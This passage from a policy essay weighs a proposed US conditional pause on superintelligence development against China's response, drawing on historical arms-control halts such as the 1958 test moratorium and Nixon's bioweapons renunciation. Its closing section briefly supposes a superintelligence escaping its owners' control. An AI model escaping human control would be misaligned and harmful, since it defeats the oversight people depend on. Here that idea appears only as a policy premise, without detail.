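Congress has written conditions like these before. A 1992 law that Bunn and Holloway describe required the United States to end nuclear tests by September 30, 1996, unless another country tested after that date. In 1986 Congress cut off funding for certain anti-satellite tests for a year, on condition that the Soviet Union also refrained. It was fairly easy to tell whether those conditions were met because other countries can detect weapons tests from a distance. A data center looks much the same from outside whether it is training a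 new model or serving customers, so the AI clause needs inspectors and a body to evaluate what they find.

### What each choice costs

Starting the pause before China answers would shorten the lead by about 2.4 months if China refused, leaving 5.6 months of an eight-month lead but only about two and a half weeks of a three-month one. A six-month pause would give Beijing a more realistic amount of time to decide, but a three-month lead would be gone before the pause ended. A legislator who thinks even a 90-day pause gives up too much of the lead could drop the early pause and keep the rest. The earlier illustration supports that choice unless the pause makes Chinese agreement substantially more likely (about 55 percent instead of 40, in the example where pausing early does more harm).

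If the pause were set at 10^25 operations, Washington would learn something from China's acceptance, because DeepSeek's known chips could already perform several times that many operations in three months. If the clause required China to ban only superintelligence, Beijing could agree without giving up anything now, and Washington would learn little. But Beijing is more likely to refuse the lower limit, because it would have to give up more.

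The Board would be slower than a presidential certificate, and its members would have to rely on agencies that answer to the president. But a president who disliked the pause could end it by refusing to certify, while one who wanted a successful summit could certify almost anything. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes another possible certifier, an American-led testing body that Hassabis has proposed to cover frontier models "no matter their country of origin." It could test Chinese models that companies wanted to sell in the United States, but it would have no such leverage over models that Chinese companies kept to themselves, which are the ones the Board would most need to know about.

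The rule for doubtful cases is probably the most important choice in the clause. In this draft, the limits lapse if the Board can't tell whether China is complying. Suppose China complied fully, but each review had a 10 percent chance of ending in a mistaken or undecided verdict that China couldn't put right in 30 days. The limits would then have only a 35 percent chance of lasting through ten reviews over five years without a break. The opposite rule would keep the limits in place until the Board proved cheating, so a hidden Chinese project could continue while the limits still applied. If each review had a 30 percent chance of exposing the project, it would have about a one in four chance of lasting two years.

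Better inspection would reduce both errors, but Beijing would want equal access to American data centers, and some of its inspectors would surely be spies. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the existing US-China dialogue on AI to prepare verification methods now. That would be worth doing before any such law passed, since 90 days is too short to invent those methods.

Companies that might have to restart development within weeks must keep their research teams together and pay for chips they can't fully use. Their readiness would protect the United States if China cheated, but it would also let an American company pull ahead quickly if Washington changed its mind, and Beijing would insist on the same readiness for its own companies. Letting the limits expire after five years creates a similar worry, because both countries could spend the last year preparing to restart. Without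 an expiry date, however, Congress might leave the limits in place after developers had solved the safety problem.

An unwilling president could keep the pause from ever beginning by nominating nobody to the Board. Congress could name interim members from existing agencies or start the pause on a fixed date. But an administration could then make no serious offer to China, let the 90 days run out, and report that Beijing had refused.

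## Learning from earlier cases of stopping first in arms control

Nobody has yet tested a conditional halt on AI, but Washington and Moscow several times stopped work on a weapon without waiting for a treaty. When the United States announced cuts to its nuclear arsenal in 1991, the Soviet Union responded within eight days with cuts of its own. After Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them and then secretly violated it for at least 17 years. The country that stopped first never suffered serious military harm. This supports the case for a ban, but less strongly than it seems to, because governments that stopped first mostly gave up weapons they could spare.

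### The moratorium that Khrushchev broke

President Eisenhower was interested in halting nuclear tests years before he agreed to do it. According to records published by the National Security Archive, he told his National Security Council in May 1954 that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot." Lewis Strauss, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials replied that the United States needed tests to stay ahead. Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them.

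In 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared a halt to nuclear testing, and the United States stopped that autumn after a test on October 30. The US government had prepared fairly well. A working group had studied how a country might hide underground tests, and the CIA had estimated how a moratorium would affect Soviet weapons. But no treaty bound either side. By January 1960 the American promise had formally expired, and TIME's *The Atom* (1960) carried the headline "Freedom to Test," though neither superpower tested for another 20 months.

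On August 30, 1961, shortly after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It tested on September 1, and by the end of October it had set off explosions estimated at 30 and 50 megatons. When the United States and Britain asked it to stop immediately, the Soviet negotiator in Geneva responded by rereading the August announcement aloud.

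Either country was free to resume testing, so this wasn't strictly cheating. President Kennedy, quoted in *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*, complained that Moscow had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation." Other countries could easily detect the explosions, but not the months of work before them.

The United States could respond quickly because it had made some preparations too. A State Department list of documents shows that on August 8, three weeks before the Soviet announcement, the White House asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby testing plan. The United States carried out its first test, a small one underground, on September 15, two weeks after the first Soviet test. A large series in the Pacific could not begin until 1962.

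The military setback was therefore modest, particularly as both countries had kept all their existing bombs. The damage to trust lasted much longer. In October 1961 Glenn Seaborg, by then the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to the secretary of state to oppose another moratorium without controls. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, quotes Jack Matlock, a former ambassador to Moscow, as saying that officials remembered the episode more than 20 years later and were determined "never to be taken in again."

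### The moratorium that Reagan refused

Khrushchev's decision later worked against Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, and extended the halt several times, ending it after the United States tested in February 1987. During those 19 months, the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

Distrust was only part of the reason. Bidgood and Revill explain that the United States was halfway through building a new generation of nuclear weapons, while Soviet modernization had slowed. Some American officials also believed that Moscow had rushed through an unusual number of tests just before stopping. President Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests," so a mutual halt would leave the Americans unable to catch up. A Soviet paper written for the 1986 Reykjavik summit suggests he had some reason for suspicion. According to the paper,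 limits on testing could restrict American advantages in areas such as directed energy weapons, which mattered for Reagan's planned missile shield.

In December 1985 Gorbachev offered to let in American inspectors if Washington joined the halt to nuclear testing, and TIME reported that the administration "began listening." But Reagan decided that same month that the United States would have to go on testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. Inspectors could have settled whether the Soviet Union was cheating, but the United States had its own reason to keep testing. When Gorbachev extended the moratorium again in August 1986, the State Department said a halt was not in the security interests of America or its friends, according to the Los Angeles Times. Analysts at FBIS, the government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought Gorbachev was speaking mainly to Reagan's critics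 in the West (FBIS 1986).

The moratorium did the Soviet Union little harm, and it eventually led to progress on verifying limits on nuclear tests. Reagan countered by inviting Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada. Experts from the two countries met six times in 1986 and 1987, and they held a joint verification experiment in 1988. Two older treaties limiting nuclear explosions, which the United States had refused to ratify without better verification, took effect in 1990. Some historians also credit the moratorium with softening Western suspicion of Gorbachev, but he was making many other concessions at the time, so it's hard to say how much the moratorium contributed.

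If American companies stopped just after finishing their most capable models, Chinese officials could repeat Reagan's complaint almost word for word, saying that the Americans had done what they needed to do and wanted to freeze everyone else in place. Bidgood and Revill advise that a government that wants its rival to stop too should act when both are at similar stages of modernization. In AI, that would mean waiting until China had nearly caught up, which is what American opponents of a ban want to prevent.

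### The withdrawals of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical ones from surface ships and attack submarines, and cancel several missile programs. He would do this whether or not Moscow responded. The next day, according to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2012), crews at the country's 11 strategic bomber bases taxied their aircraft away from the alert areas. By evening no American bomber was on alert, for the first time in more than 30 years.

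Gorbachev replied on October 5. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells and mines, take 503 long-range missiles off alert and stop nuclear tests for a year. Bush and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further steps in January 1992. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018).

Both governments wanted these cuts for their own reasons. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made Bush worry about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, and he also wanted to save money. Many of the weapons had few defenders left in Washington. The Navy was already interested in taking nuclear Tomahawk missiles off its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser called one of the canceled missiles "a terrible program." The Soviet economy was collapsing, and an official in Moscow estimated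 that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles.

Gorbachev's 1991 nuclear test moratorium also succeeded where a similar one six years earlier had failed. It prompted a bill in Congress for a one-year American halt, which became law in October 1992, and the United States has not tested since. But the second moratorium came when the Cold War was ending and both countries had largely finished their new weapons.

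Bidgood and Revill suggest that the manner of the announcement also mattered. Gorbachev published his 1985 offer a day after writing to Reagan, which made it look like propaganda. But by Koch's account, Bush gave Moscow only a few hours' notice, less than Gorbachev had given Washington. Bush briefed Gorbachev through a diplomat and then telephoned him, and the two men knew each other well. That relationship, and the fact that both sides had stopped building, probably mattered more than the amount of notice.

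It is hard to say whether Moscow kept all its promises, because no treaty ever covered the tactical weapons and so no inspectors counted them. The Russians also did not adopt every measure Bush had proposed. The United States could accept the uncertainty because it had kept its long-range nuclear forces.

### Nixon and the secret Soviet program

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons should worry supporters of a unilateral ban most. On November 25, 1969, he announced that the United States would give up these weapons and confine its research to defense. In testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) says that the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. Moscow at first opposed a British proposal for a treaty against biological weapons, then changed its mind in 1971. The two superpowers negotiated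 the final text and removed the British provisions for on-site verification.

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own program. The program grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Western governments got a detailed account only in October 1989, when the director of one of the institutes defected to Britain. American and British officials then raised the matter with Soviet leaders as many as 15 times in 14 months, and Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the program existed. Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

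American restraint doesn't seem to have tempted the Soviet leaders into this. Their program had begun in 1928, when no other country had one. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, adds that Soviet biology had fallen behind, and its scientists "play[ed] the military card" to get support for genetic engineering, a motive that had little to do with strategy. Chinese researchers who wanted a larger share of the country's chips would have a similar incentive to tell generals what superintelligence could do.

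American agencies also undermined Nixon's message. The FBI and the Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research, and after the renunciation they used a double agent to report that a secret offensive program was continuing. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials that this did not affect Moscow's decision. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a longer history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, says the deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. The Soviet military may have been impossible to convince anyway. The United States invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility, but a Russian scholar later said the military would not have believed American assurances, whatever the proof.

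Yet the United States lost very little. Nixon's science advisers had found germs slow to act, unreliable in the field and unpredictable, and his National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great." The country kept its nuclear arsenal and its chemical weapons, which the council valued more than germs. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the order behind the announcement, told officials to stop using the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and to refer to the two programs separately. Leitenberg found that the delivery systems for the hidden Soviet weapons could not have reached the continental United States outside Alaska. Europe and China were the likely targets.

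### What separated success from failure

The table compares the four cases with an American halt on superintelligence.

| Halt | How much did those who stopped value what they gave up? | Could they restart quickly? | Could they see what the rival was doing? | Did the rival want to stop too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear tests, 1958–61** | A good deal | The US tested again in two weeks, but large tests took longer | Explosions, but not preparations | For almost three years |
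| **Biological weapons, 1969** | Little | No, after destroying stocks and converting plants | Very little | No |
| **Soviet nuclear tests, 1985–87** | Fairly little, after a busy round of tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Nuclear withdrawals, 1991** | Little | Only in part | Only in part | Yes |
| **US halt on superintelligence** | A great deal, if it would be decisive | Training, yes; the lead, perhaps not | Large data centers, but not what they are running | Unclear |

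The United States did not need every safeguard to stop first safely. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons was safe even though the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale, because the United States could do without them. Bush needed no inspectors for most of his measures because Moscow wanted similar cuts. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, the United States had neither of these protections, but it noticed at once and could resume its own tests. The ability to restart is worth much less if a breach stays hidden, as the Soviet biological program did.

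An American halt on superintelligence would have none of these protections in full. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, as many on both sides of the debate expect, it would be the opposite of a weapon of little use. No government in the four cases unilaterally gave up something it believed would decide the contest. This is probably because governments choose when to go first, and they tend to do so with weapons they no longer need or never much liked. Good results with such weapons are therefore weak evidence of how a major sacrifice would turn out.

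An AI lead would also be harder to recover than a testing program. When Kennedy resumed tests, American scientists continued from roughly where they had stopped, and the existing arsenal had kept deterring Moscow during the pause. AI companies would restart against rivals that had used the time to catch up. The 1958 moratorium lasted 34 months. If the United States began a halt of that length with an eight-month lead, and China advanced at 0.8 times the American pace before the halt, China would make about 27 months' worth of progress at that earlier American pace, more than three times the lead.

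A shorter halt would reduce that risk, but it would also be less convincing. Bidgood and Revill advise governments that want a response to take steps that are costly and hard to reverse, while the experience of 1961 supports a halt that a country can end quickly, with a standby plan ready. Washington can't fully do both. A halt it can end quickly seems safer for AI, where a breach might be hard to see and months would matter, even if Beijing would be slower to believe in it.

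What China wants is the most uncertain part of the comparison. Bidgood and Revill think unilateral steps work better once weapons development has plateaued, and AI is nowhere near that point. China is still catching up, which puts it closer to Reagan's position in 1985 than to Gorbachev's in 1991. But Reagan had a weapons program he was determined to finish, while Beijing has not adopted superintelligence as a goal.

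All four cases are also about Washington and Moscow, but a more recent one involves China. In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles fired directly at satellites from Earth. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Sarah Erickson reports that no other major space power has yet reciprocated, and Tong Zhao describes the Chinese and Russian responses as negative. Zhao suggests that Beijing would find such proposals easier to accept from a country outside the rivalry. As an example of slower movement, he notes that China has resisted a formal agreement with the United States on announcing missile launches in advance but now announces some of them anyway.

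### A weapon its owner can't control

Supporters of a ban can answer that the most important similarity between superintelligence and biological weapons is that their owners might not be able to control them. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) justified renouncing biological weapons by citing their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences." His advisers thought the weapons useless partly because a general can't plan a campaign around an epidemic that might infect his own troops. An uncontrollable superintelligence would be just as useless to its owner, so a country would lose nothing by declining to build one.

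On that view, Nixon's decision is a good model for a narrow ban. He didn't wait for Moscow to do the same, and he kept defensive research and the other weapons that made biological ones unnecessary. A ban on superintelligence alone would likewise leave defensive AI and the nuclear arsenal in place, though the Sanders-Casar bill goes further.

The comparison depends on a judgment that nobody can yet make as confidently about superintelligence. Nixon had the results of extensive weapons tests and a six-month review involving every relevant agency. Soviet leaders had the same unreliable germs, but they paid scientists to engineer strains that would be more useful in war. Chinese developers might similarly treat poor control of superintelligence as a technical problem to solve rather than a reason to stop.

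Even if the comparison with biological weapons is right, the United States would still need China to stop. Distance protected Americans from most Soviet germs, but it wouldn't protect them from an escaped superintelligence.
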